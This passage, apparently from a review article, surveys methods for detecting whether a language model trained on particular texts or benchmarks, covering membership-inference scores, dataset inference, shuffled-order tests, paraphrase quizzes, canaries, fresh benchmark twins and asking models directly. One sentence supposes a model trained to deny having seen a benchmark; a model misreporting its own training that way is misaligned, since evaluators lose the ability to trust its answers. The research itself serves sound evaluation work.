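Duan and colleagues tested five scores on Pythia, a family of models trained on a public collection called the Pile. The non-members came from a random part of the Pile that its creators had set aside as a test set. For the largest model, with 12 billion weights, AUROCs over the whole collection were 0.513 for raw loss, 0.515 for zlib, 0.521 for Min-K% and 0.558 for the reference score.

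Overlap between the two sets is part of the reason. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a held-out Wikipedia text also appeared in the training data, so these non-members were partly familiar. Removing texts with a lot of overlap creates another problem, because the remaining texts are unusual. After strict filtering, Meeus and colleagues' word counter reached an AUROC of 0.78 on medical papers and 0.86 on computer code. Even with milder filtering, it reached 0.68 on code. Code was the only domain where Duan and colleagues had found scores well above chance, so those scores may have had nothing to do with memory.

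*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids filtering altogether. Developers usually shuffle their data before training, so the texts used before a given step and those used after it are random samples from the same collection. A copy of the model saved at that step has trained on the first group but not the second. Wang and colleagues used a copy of Pythia saved at step 97,000 of 143,000. Four kinds of blind classifier scored between 0.490 and 0.505, so the groups were well matched. Six attacks, on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, scored between 0.487 and 0.513. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best hit rate was 2.5%, on the smallest model, and the same attack had a hit rate of 0.6% on the largest.

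With a standard error of about 0.013, these results can't exclude a true AUROC of 0.52. The members also came from all of training up to that step, so many appeared early enough that the model could have forgotten them.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, report higher scores on texts that also pass the blind test. They tested 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public at every stage, and matched members to non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best average AUROC was 0.68. The zlib score did best among the attacks that need no labelled examples, averaging 0.59 on general pre-training text and 0.78 on data from the middle stage of training. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of data, because curated maths problems such as those in GSM8K were much easier to detect than anything else, which is encouraging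 for anyone testing the pencil problem. But when the team deliberately mismatched members and non-members, some AUROCs moved by as much as 0.42, far more than the best score's margin over chance.

### Four thousand reference models

Scores that take little compute might do badly because they are crude, or because ordinary training leaves little to detect. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran LiRA at scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to a billion weights on random halves of a collection of web text, which held 100 million texts in the largest experiment. Each attack used 128 reference models. Doubling that number improved the AUROC by only 0.2%, so adding more would have helped very little.

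They first trained the models in the ordinary way, with one pass through the data and 20 tokens per weight:

| Weights (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

LiRA clearly beat chance but never reached 0.70. Hayes and colleagues had expected about the same result at every model size and couldn't fully explain the drops. When they kept the amount of data fixed, larger models leaked more. In OLMo-Detect, by contrast, scores rose as models grew from one billion to 13 billion weights, then levelled off at 32 billion. Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on how well weaker attacks can do in the same setting. That seems right for attacks based on loss, but their models are much smaller than today's frontier models.

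Differences in training can explain why recognition was so much better in Orhan's experiments, where one exposure was nearly enough for a perfect score. Orhan chose conditions that favoured memory, whereas in ordinary training a text is one of millions, and thousands of later updates partly overwrite its effect. Hayes and colleagues also found that texts from late in training were easier to detect. The measure can't explain the difference, because both studies estimate the AUROC from loss.

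Repeating training data makes membership easier to detect, as it did in Hubble. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUROC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. For another model, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

The choice of non-members can also make attacks on fine-tuned models look more successful than they are. In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to memorise questions and answers. Their attack changes the weights slightly to raise the loss on an item, then measures how far the model's activations move. It separated members from non-members much better than earlier attacks. But some of the non-members had deliberately wrong answers, and the model's factual knowledge could be enough to distinguish these from correct ones.

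### Recognised but not reproducible

Hayes and colleagues then took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members of the 140-million-weight model's training data. Of these, 713 were members. For each text, the team gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. Even for the most extractable member, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

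A single memory strength would produce this result, even though it looks like familiarity without recollection, because membership inference needs only a detectable change in loss, while extraction needs the loss itself to be low. If a model's average loss on the 50 tokens is 3, the probability of generating all of them is e<sup>−150</sup>, or about 10<sup>−65</sup>. If training on the text lowers the average loss by 0.1, the exact continuation becomes about 150 times more likely. That change could be clear evidence of membership if loss on the text varies little among models that weren't trained on it. But the probability of generating the continuation is still only about 10<sup>−63</sup>, which is far too low for extraction.

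Failing to extract the pencil problem from a model is therefore poor evidence that the model never trained on it. A high membership score also does not imply that the model can recite the problem.

### What an AUROC of 0.70 is worth

For a score with an AUROC of 0.70 and equal variances, *d'* is √2 × *z*(0.70), or 0.74. If higher scores mean greater familiarity, a 1% false-alarm rate requires a criterion 2.33 standard deviations above the non-members' mean. That is 1.58 standard deviations above the members' mean, so the hit rate is Φ(−1.58), or just under 6%.

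The table shows the consequences for 10,000 texts:

| Share of members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Flagged texts that are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 283 of 5,000 | 50 of 5,000 | 85% |
| 1% | 6 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 5% |

In both cases the attack misses 94% of the members. When members are rare, about 19 out of 20 examples it flags as members are non-members. Researchers usually test attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes the flags look more reliable than they are when members are rare.

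Real scores can be less accurate than this at strict thresholds. Hayes and colleagues found that 71% of their 1,000 top-scoring texts were members. If those texts came from the full pool of about 14 million, half of them members, an equal-variance model with an AUROC of 0.68 would predict about 94%. The shortfall may be because LiRA estimates each curve from only about 64 models, so many of the most extreme of the 14 million ratios are probably extreme through estimation error. Hayes and colleagues also found that many individual verdicts could flip when they retrained the models with the data in a different order.

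AUROC can also understate the threat an attack poses. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else. Its AUROC would be barely above 0.5, yet it would be a serious threat to the people it identified. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the hit rate at a very low false-alarm rate, as well as the whole ROC.

### Pooling weak evidence

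An evaluator often wants to know about a whole benchmark, not a single item, and averaging helps here as it did with the once-seen questions in Hubble. With *n* suspect items and *n* matched controls, the difference between their mean scores has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations, so

$$z = d'\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

An AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to a *d'* of only 0.18, but with 500 suspect items and 500 matched ones, *z* is about 2.8. If the model had trained on neither set, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 400 tests.

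Maini and colleagues built a method called dataset inference on this logic. An author provides published texts and comparable texts that the author has never shared. The investigator computes 52 membership scores for every text and uses half of the texts to learn which scores best separate the two sets. A statistical test on the other half then checks whether the combined score still separates them. The test uses separate texts because, with 52 scores to choose from, some combination would separate almost any two sets by chance.

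On Pythia, the method detected training on all 20 parts of the Pile with 1,000 texts from each set. It raised no false alarms when both sets were held-out data. However, Maini and colleagues set their significance threshold at 0.1, so one innocent developer in ten would be flagged if the test worked as designed. That is too lenient for an accusation of copying, although many of their p-values were far below the threshold.

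Pooling magnifies a mismatch between suspect and control items as much as it magnifies the effect of memory. If the suspect items are 0.18 standard deviations easier than the controls for a reason other than memory, *z* is again 2.8, and with 5,000 items in each group it is nearly 9. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that ordinary differences in topic between blog posts were enough to cause false accusations. An author could exploit this by holding back posts of a different kind to serve as controls.

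Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested dataset inference and two alternatives on sets the size of a benchmark. Only 201 of 335 tests gave the correct result on models whose makers disclose enough to check the answer. Dataset inference did well when it had unseen texts from the same source, and was correct in 28 of 32 tests on parts of the Pile. It produced false positives when the suspect items and controls came from benchmark splits that differed in ways unrelated to training. One alternative trains a small model to write artificial controls, but a few thousand texts were too few for it to learn to write convincing ones. The other checks whether showing the model one benchmark item makes it less confident on another, but this failed to identify which split the model had trained on.

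A benchmark can supply properly matched controls only if its makers held back a random share of the problems before publication.

### The missing false-positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that even careful controls aren't enough to prove an accusation. A convincing accusation needs a known false-positive rate, which is how often the test would accuse the developer if the developer had left this text out:

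$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\left[\,T(f, x) \in S\,\right]$$

Here *D*₀ is the training data without the text *x*, *T* is the score, and *S* is the range of scores that leads to an accusation. The probability is over repeated training runs. Measuring it would require retraining the model many times without *x*, which outsiders lack the data and money to do.

The usual substitute is to apply the test to other texts that the model can't have seen. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example of how this can fail. Suppose a model trained without *x* gives *x* a low loss in half of all training runs, but always gives other unseen texts a high loss. Testing on the other texts would give an estimated false-positive rate of zero, when the true rate for *x* is 50%. LiRA avoids this error by retraining, but this is impractical for models that take too much compute to retrain.

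Choosing better controls raises further problems. Texts written after the model's cutoff date differ in content, as the blind classifiers showed. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but the developer may have collected that source a year earlier, so neither group would contain members. Unpublished drafts, which Maini and colleagues suggested, are usually less polished than the published version.

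A subtler problem is that publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random and could have chosen "Leo Osborne" instead. If a developer removed every Harry Potter book from the training data, the model would still assign the real text a higher probability than a version with the other name, because it was trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. Concluding that the model had trained on the books would be a source error, because its familiarity comes from these other texts.

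This objection matters more in a copyright case than in a contamination check. If a model learned the pencil problem from a forum post that discusses the answer, its score is suspect even if the developer never copied the benchmark's files.

Zhang and colleagues accept long verbatim extraction as proof, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage by chance. Extraction would have missed all 713 of the members that LiRA identified, however. Their other main solution is to put something random in the text before publishing it. Suppose that the makers of the pencil benchmark include a random nine-digit number in its files. Later, they compare a model's loss on that number with its loss on 999 others drawn in the same way. If the model never trained on the number or on anything influenced by it, all 1,000 numbers are equally likely to have the lowest loss. The published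 number would come first only once in 1,000 times. More generally, if the makers accuse the developer whenever the published number ranks among the lowest *k* of *N* candidates,

$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

The bound holds for any model and doesn't depend on the shape of the loss distributions. The unused numbers are ideal lures, because only chance determined which number went into the files. The Harry Potter problem also disappears, because nobody has a reason to quote a meaningless number. But the makers have to plan the test before publication, and a positive result shows only that the number reached the training data. A model could learn the number without learning any of the answers. The test can also miss contamination, because a scraper could remove the number and keep every question.

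## Behavioural tests for benchmark contamination

Membership scores usually need the probabilities that a model gives to each token, which companies increasingly withhold for commercial models. An outsider who suspects that such a model trained on the pencil problem can often examine only the model's replies. Asking the model to pick the original from a set of paraphrases resembles a recognition test, and asking it to finish a text resembles cued recall. An outsider can also compare the model's scores on old problems, which it may have seen in training, with its scores on new ones.

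### Preferring the published order

One behavioural test still needs probabilities, though not the weights or the training data. Benchmarks come as files, and the order of the items in the file is usually arbitrary. A model that trained on the file may have learned which item follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, join the items into one long text, compute its log-likelihood, and do the same for *m* random shuffles. If the model never trained on the file and every order was equally likely to be the published one, the published order is just another shuffle. The p-value is then

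$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles more likely than the published order}}{m + 1}$$

Suppose the pencil benchmark has a log-likelihood of −5,210 in its published order, and one of 19 shuffles scores higher. The p-value is (1 + 1)/(19 + 1), or 0.10. If no shuffle scored higher, it would be 0.05, the lowest value possible with 19 shuffles. A p-value of one in a million would take about a million shuffles.

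To get around this limit, Oren and colleagues also split the file into about 50 runs of neighbouring items. For each run, they take the log-likelihood of the published order and subtract the average log-likelihood of the shuffled orders. They then test whether the average difference across runs is above zero. If the differences averaged 2 with a standard deviation of 5, the *t* statistic would be 2/(5/√50), or 2.8, for a p-value of about 0.003.

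Every shuffle contains the same items, so easy wording raises the likelihood of every ordering about equally. The items serve as their own controls, which avoids the mismatch between items and controls that undermined many membership tests.

Oren and colleagues checked the method on a model with 1.4 billion weights, trained on 20 billion tokens with ten test sets mixed in. Test sets that appeared ten or more times gave p-values of 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> or lower. Those that appeared once gave p-values from 0.16 to 0.48, so the method missed them. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

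They then tested five public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions, which is borderline after so many tests. They concluded that the models were unlikely to have seen most of these test sets more than two to ten times. That seems too confident for a model such as Llama 2, which trained on about a hundred times as much text as their test model, leaving more opportunity for a memorised test set to be forgotten.

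A positive result is strong evidence that the model trained on the file, but only if the order of its items was arbitrary. The test flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 files for models that could not have trained on them. One of these models, GPT-2, is older than MMLU. Files with numbered items or adjacent near-duplicates can produce this error, because a model may assign that order a higher probability even if it has never seen the file. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model it tried except one. One of the flagged benchmarks, XQuAD, groups questions about the same passage together, so some of those positives may be false. Makers of new benchmarks can prevent the problem by shuffling the items before publication and saying so.

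A null result is much weaker evidence, because the test can miss contamination if the training data contained the file only once, or contained the same questions one at a time on different web pages.

### Picking the original from its paraphrases

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Data Contamination Quiz*, test recognition with a multiple-choice question that has five options. One is the original item, three are versions in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms, such as "purchases" for "buys", and the fifth is "none of the provided options". The original and the reworded versions mean nearly the same thing, so a model that keeps choosing the original presumably remembers its wording.

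Models also favour some answer letters over others, just as some people in forced-choice experiments prefer the item on the left. Golchin and Surdeanu therefore first give a quiz with four paraphrases and no original. On 100 news items from the AG News dataset, GPT-4 chose A 29 times and "none" 71 times, and never chose B, C or D. When the original replaced the paraphrase at B, GPT-4 chose B 88 times. It chose C 80 times when the original was at C, and D 75 times when the original was at D. Golchin and Surdeanu report the contamination level as the highest score among the letters that the model did not already favour.

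They tested the quiz by training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets newer than the models. For GPT-3.5, the contamination estimate was 87% when all 100 quiz items came from the MeetingBank items it had trained on, 49% when half did, and 3% when none did.

The quiz's estimates for whole datasets are more accurate than its classifications of single items. With the other dataset, AuTexTification, it estimated GPT-3.5's contamination at 48%, and the true figure was 50%. But the reported precision and recall imply that GPT-3.5 picked the original for only 35 of the 50 items it had seen, and also for 13 of the 50 it hadn't. The estimate was close because the 15 misses and 13 false alarms happened to nearly cancel. The false-alarm rate in that quiz was 26%, compared with 5% when all the items were new, for unclear reasons. The higher rate casts doubt on the team's view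 that their design avoids overestimates.

Duarte and colleagues built a similar quiz, DE-COP, for books. The model has to pick out a passage from the book when it is shown with three paraphrases written by Claude 2. The quiz repeats each question with the options in all 24 possible orders to average out the model's preference for particular answer letters. The evaluator then compares the model's accuracy on a suspect book with its accuracy on books published after its training. On models whose probabilities are available, this method separated suspect books from new ones with an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.84 for Min-K%.

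Two models without full access to probabilities, ChatGPT and Claude 2.1, could recognise far more than they could reproduce. Golchin and Surdeanu found the same with benchmark items:

| Material | Model | Picked the original | Completed the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K training items | GPT-4 | 79% | 2% |
| XSum news summaries | GPT-4 | 95% | 7% |
| MeetingBank items, after deliberate training | GPT-3.5 | 87% | 1% |
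| Passages from suspect books | ChatGPT | 72% | 1% |
| Passages from suspect books | Claude 2.1 | 73% | 8% |

The first row is especially useful because OpenAI has said that GPT-4 trained on most of GSM8K's training items. A completion test alone would have missed nearly all of that exposure. A single memory strength could explain the gap between completing an item and picking it out, as it could for the invented facts that Davidson and colleagues taught their models, because the original only has to be stronger in memory than three alternatives to be picked.

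A model might also pick the original because people write differently from machines. In Golchin and Surdeanu's planted experiment, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rarely picked the originals of new items, which suggests that this rarely happens with them. The experiment didn't test GPT-4, which had written the paraphrases and might recognise its own style. Duarte and colleagues found some sign of such an effect. Claude's AUROC was 0.95 when Claude had written the paraphrases and 0.88 when ChatGPT had.

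Old books could also be easier to tell from their paraphrases than new ones. Duarte and colleagues checked this by giving the quiz to ten people, who averaged 34%, compared with 25% for chance. Unlike the models, the people did better on the new books, though some were not native speakers and may have struggled with older prose. This check makes it less likely that the old passages just stood out. It can't show that a model trained on the book itself, because people often quote popular books online.

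### Completing an item from a cue

In a cued recall test, the evaluator shows part of an item and checks whether the model can supply the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba. They gave it the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems drawn from the MATH benchmark. The model completed 54.6% of the questions exactly, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed no questions exactly.

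The zero is the false-alarm rate on new problems of a similar kind, and it makes lucky guessing an unlikely explanation for the 54.6%. The result also cast doubt on earlier research in which Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when trained with random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that only correct rewards produced steady improvement on freshly generated arithmetic problems.

The missing part can also be a single answer option. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, hid one wrong option from each MMLU question and asked models to supply it. ChatGPT produced the exact option 52% of the time and GPT-4 57%. Being able to solve a question is little help in guessing a wrong option, which makes wrong options a good target for this test. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*,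 an essay arguing that human-level AI is impossible, say this behaviour is hard to explain without exposure to the benchmark.

But a model could also guess the missing option from question writers' habits, such as using numbers from the question as options. If the pencil problem offered 24, 27 and 432, a model could guess 18 because it's another number in the question. Without the same test on unseen questions, we don't know how much of the 52% is guessing.

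Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, ran that control for a related test by Deng's team, which hides an informative word in the question. They used GPQA, a set of expert science questions newer than the GPT-3.5 model they tested. GPT-3.5 guessed 38.8% of the hidden words correctly before training on the questions and 88.8% afterwards.

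Ravichander and colleagues then hid only words to which a small language model gave low probability, and dropped any that another small model could predict. GPT-3.5 supplied 6.6% of the remaining words before exposure and 84.8% after. Treating these as false-alarm and hit rates gives a *d'* of about 2.5, up from 1.5. Choosing harder words removed most of the false alarms but only a few of the hits.

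Even so, individual successes can mislead. On a school science benchmark, GPT-4 supplied the word "photosynthesis" in a question about what is produced during a certain process, but anyone who has taken biology might guess that word.

A model's failure to recall a text is harder to interpret than a success. GPT-4 had reproduced passages from *New York Times* articles nearly word for word, and the newspaper used these reproductions as evidence in its lawsuit against OpenAI. By May 2024, Ravichander and colleagues could no longer get exact reproductions. They suspect that later training or output filters caused the change, but neither would alter what the model had originally trained on.

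Chat models may also fail because they don't treat the cue as text to continue. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they tried to audit frontier models in *Uncovering the Tells*. Their method has a model predict the next token at 16 chosen places in a text, with and without excerpts from similar texts in the same dataset. The excerpts usually help with new text, but can interfere when the model has memorised the exact wording. The score is the share of changed predictions that went from right to wrong. In one patent that the test model had trained on, the excerpts made 11 predictions wrong and corrected two, for a score of 0.85. In a newer patent, they made one wrong and corrected ten, for a score of 0.09.

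Across 11 open models, this score separated datasets that the model had trained on from later ones with an average AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.73 for verbatim completion from a 50-token opening. This advantage may partly reflect familiarity with a type of text, since the "new" datasets often differed from the old ones in subject. Zarzecki and colleagues found that CoDeC, a similar method, could not identify the training split. It flagged both held-out text and training text in all 16 of their comparisons on the Pile.

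The audit was inconclusive on commercial models. When Lau and colleagues asked two Claude models to continue a text without the excerpts, 93% of replies were in the voice of an assistant, and the right token appeared at about 1% of positions. Kimi and DeepSeek models did continue the text, but their scores on suspect benchmarks were close to those on new ones. MMLU, which has been online for years, scored no higher than the new datasets on any of the five models. One reason may be that strong models predict familiar and unfamiliar text so well that the excerpts change few predictions, in which case the test could become less sensitive as models improve.

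### Planted strings and reference solutions

The most convincing recall test uses a long random string that nobody could guess. Benchmark makers can put such a string, called a canary, in every file, partly so that developers can find and remove the files. If a model later produces the canary on request, a copy reached its training data. The chance of guessing nine random digits is one in a billion, so a false alarm is practically impossible. As with the random numbers that Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend, the canary can leak without the questions, or the questions without the canary. A model may also assign the canary a slightly higher probability than unused strings long before it can recite it. Failure to recite the canary is therefore weaker evidence that it was absent from the training data than a test in which it ranks no higher than unused strings.

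*DyePack* makes recall easier by planting test items whose target answers are chosen at random. A model that trained on the test set may learn these answers, and an auditor can check its choices without seeing any probabilities. If the benchmark's makers plant eight patterns, each with four possible answers, a model that never trained on them would match all eight targets once in 65,536 tries, and at least six of them about 0.4% of the time. The auditor therefore knows the false-positive rate before testing any model, which is not possible with a quiz about ordinary items.

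A reference solution can serve as the string when a benchmark has no planted items. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real bugs in public Python projects and checks the fixes with each project's own tests. According to Landgrebe and Smith, OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found that 59.4% had serious flaws, including tests that rejected correct fixes. They also found that frontier models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions without searching for them.

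These two problems make each other worse. A test that rejects valid fixes may still accept the official one, which gives a model that remembers the official fix an advantage over a model that is better at programming. A high score would then partly reflect exposure to the official fix, and a low score could be due to bad tests.

A recalled fix doesn't prove that the benchmark's own files leaked, however, because the model could have learned it from the projects' code, where the fixes were already public. Either source would affect the score in much the same way.

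### When recall is decisive

Reproducing a text word for word seems like proof of having seen it, but there are several ways to do it. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, studied texts that the Pythia models could complete exactly, taking 32 tokens as the cue and the next 32 as the target. They sorted these texts into three groups:

- **Recitation** covers texts with at least six copies in the training data, such as software licences and Bible verses.
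- **Reconstruction** covers texts that follow a simple repeating or counting pattern, which a model can continue without having seen them.
- **Recollection** covers everything else, so these are texts that the model reproduced after few exposures and without an obvious pattern.

Recitation accounted for most of the completed texts at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.5% of the total in a model with 70 million parameters to 11.3% in one with 12 billion. Reconstruction barely grew, which suggests that even the small models had learned the simple patterns.

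Prashanth and colleagues define "recollection" by how rare and how patterned the text is. Unlike recollection in psychology, it doesn't require retrieving anything about when or where the model encountered the text. The category's boundaries are also rough. Many of the recollected passages were legal or religious texts that differed slightly from common ones, and some of the recollected code followed patterns that the team's simple rules didn't detect.

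The division helps determine what a completed benchmark item proves. Completing a counting exercise exactly does not prove exposure, because the model could have reconstructed it. Completing an item that appears on hundreds of websites may be recitation, which shows that the model was exposed to the item but not which copy was responsible. Completing a long, oddly worded item that appears in only one place is the most informative, because it points to that place as the source.

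A model can complete a test item exactly without having trained on an exact copy of it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that near-duplicates and overlapping fragments can be enough, although a close variant of a test item also counts as contamination.

Recall is close to decisive evidence that a model has seen a test item when the text it must reproduce is long and hard to guess, and when the same model fails on comparable new items. The MATH-500 result meets these conditions fairly well. Even then, recall doesn't show how much seeing the item affected the model's score.

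### Scores on fresh twins

An evaluator can test whether exposure inflated a score by writing new items that match the old ones and comparing scores on the two sets. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the originals on properties such as the number of steps and how often people solved them. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little or no gap.

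A small gap is weak evidence of contamination in a single model. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so for a model that solves 80% of both sets, the difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A gap of three points could be due to chance.

A larger gap can arise even if the model remembers no test items. Developers may train on thousands of artificial problems in the style of GSM8K, or keep whichever version of a model scores best on it. Either would fit the model to the benchmark's patterns, such as its typical wording and the size of its numbers. The model would then do worse on new problems that depart slightly from those patterns.

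The GSM1k team measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K problems. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps between their GSM8K and GSM1k scores, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. This suggests that memory contributed to the gaps. But training on problems in the same style would also raise these probabilities, so the correlation can't separate the two causes.

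Practice can also raise scores equally on old and new problems, which leaves no gap to detect. Angulo and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of contamination, in which a new item follows an old template. To check for it, they recommend choosing a set of harmless changes before testing, such as new names, new numbers and irrelevant extra clauses. They also recommend reporting the scores on the original and changed items with their margins of error. A drop larger than chance would explain is evidence that the model relies on the template, though they don't call it proof.

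Exposure to a question can also make a model do worse on a very close twin, as the WinoGrande pairs in Hubble illustrated. A model that remembers 27 as the answer to the pencil problem might give 27 again when the school buys 20 boxes. The gap between its scores on the originals and the twins would then exaggerate how much exposure had helped.

Evaluators can compare a model's confidence instead of its accuracy. *LastingBench* (2025) describes PaCoST, which pairs each test item with a similar counterpart and checks whether the model is more confident on the originals. Pairing removes much of the variation in difficulty between items, as it did when Y.R. chose between a studied picture and its lookalikes. The test works only if the counterparts are as natural and as hard as the originals.

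Comparisons between unmatched benchmarks are much less useful. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Part of SWE-bench Pro uses private code, so contamination may explain some of the difference. But its makers also chose longer and harder tasks, so the effect of contamination can't be determined from the two scores alone.

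### Leaks in other words

Developers have an advantage over outsiders because they can search their training data. A common method looks for long strings that a test item and a training document share. For GPT-4, OpenAI checked whether any of three 50-character pieces of an item appeared in the data. This would miss the following version of the pencil problem:

> Eighteen cartons of two dozen pencils arrive at a school with 16 classes. If the classes share the pencils equally, how many does each class get?

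Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a model with 13 billion weights to GPT-4's level, even though the items passed the usual overlap filters. But the Hubble team found that training on paraphrases of MMLU questions didn't improve performance on the originals. The amount of training may explain the difference, since the Hubble team mixed its paraphrases into a huge body of other text. Paraphrased leaks aren't always harmful, but finding no overlap doesn't rule out a harmful one.

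Most behavioural tests share this blind spot. A model trained only on the version with cartons would have no basis for preferring the original wording in a quiz, completing it exactly, or favouring the published order of the items. Comparing performance on the original items and their fresh twins could reveal the advantage, but it can't show whether a paraphrased leak or practice with the format caused it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that Min-K% performs worse on paraphrases. It recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as the result of one method with one level of access, not as evidence of clean training data.

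### Asking the model

The easiest test is to ask a model whether it has seen the pencil problem before. The answer would be useful if the model could access the traces that training left in it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested a related ability in 21 open models. They took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured how much more probable one was than the other under each model. They also asked each model which sentence was better, or whether each sentence was acceptable.

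If a model can access its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from different random starting weights. Song and colleagues found no such advantage, either for grammar or for predicting words. The models scored well above chance by both measures, so they seem to have understood the questions. But the agreement between a model's answers and its probabilities, corrected for chance, was only about 0.25, where 1 would be perfect.

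The models in these experiments weren't asked whether they had seen a text, but the results are still discouraging because the models showed no special access to probabilities of this kind, which are the basis of most membership scores. Song and colleagues also discuss earlier work in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same facts. Some self-knowledge may therefore be trainable, but that is a poor reason to trust a model without such training when it says it has seen a benchmark.

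A simpler explanation for a "yes" is that the model inferred it. The pencil problem looks like GSM8K, and a model may have learned in training that GSM8K is famous and widely copied. It could then infer that it had probably seen the problem, even if it hadn't. Familiarity can also produce a wrong "yes" about details, as when Davidson and colleagues' updated models accepted both the old and the new answer to a question.

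A fair test of a model's self-report would include matched new problems. Suppose a model claims to have seen 70% of GSM8K items and 65% of new ones. The hit rate looks impressive alone, but *d'*, which measures how well the model distinguishes seen items from new ones, is only 0.14. The evaluator should also put the same questions to a model that never trained on GSM8K. If its answers follow the same pattern, both models' answers reflect what the problems look like rather than what the models have seen. A "no" is equally weak evidence, since later training may have taught the model to deny exposure.

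### How reliable the detectors are

Reviews of the field are mostly pessimistic. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* examined 50 papers and sorted the assumptions behind their methods into eight categories. It tested three assumptions about individual items on real pretraining data and found that methods based on them did no better than guessing. A 2026 review of 55 studies, which Landgrebe and Smith cite, concluded that no method is consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training.

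Researchers often test detectors on contamination they planted themselves, by training a finished model on the test items. The quiz and the hidden-word test both got their best results this way. Such training is recent and concentrated, so it leaves a much stronger trace than a web page that appeared once in the training data, months before training ended. Mathis (2025), in *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs*, instead collected maths problems that had got into pretraining data by accident. None of the methods in that study reliably distinguished contaminated problems from clean ones, and combining them didn't significantly help. Contamination modestly raised accuracy at some difficulty levels, but Mathis thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason for recent progress in mathematical reasoning.

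Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2025), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, tried five detection methods on stronger models and harder benchmarks than earlier researchers had used, and found that the methods often disagreed. Ravichander and colleagues found that completion and hidden-word tests correctly identified different passages from the same books, so disagreement doesn't always mean that one method is wrong, and an auditor who uses several tests will catch more. But each extra test adds its own false alarms, and the auditor needs matched new items to count them.

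Contamination is also hard to detect in specialised models. Zarzecki and colleagues tested seven medical models, all trained on the training split of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Dataset inference failed to detect this exposure in any of them, although it had worked well on large collections of text with good controls.

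## Reading familiarity and test awareness from internal activations

The detectors described so far use a model's outputs, either its probabilities or its text. Someone who has the weights can also examine the activations, which may contain information that never reaches the output. Neuroscientists have similarly tried to detect recognition from people's brain activity, partly because a court might want to know whether a suspect recognises a crime scene, regardless of what the suspect says.

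### What a brain scan can decode

Rissman, Greely and Wagner (2010), in *Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states*, asked whether a brain scan can reveal that someone has seen something before, or only that they feel they have. Sixteen people studied about 200 faces for four seconds each. An hour later, in a scanner, they saw 400 faces, half of them new. For each face they chose one of five answers, ranging from remembering details of having studied it to being sure it was new. Their mean *d'* was 1.15.

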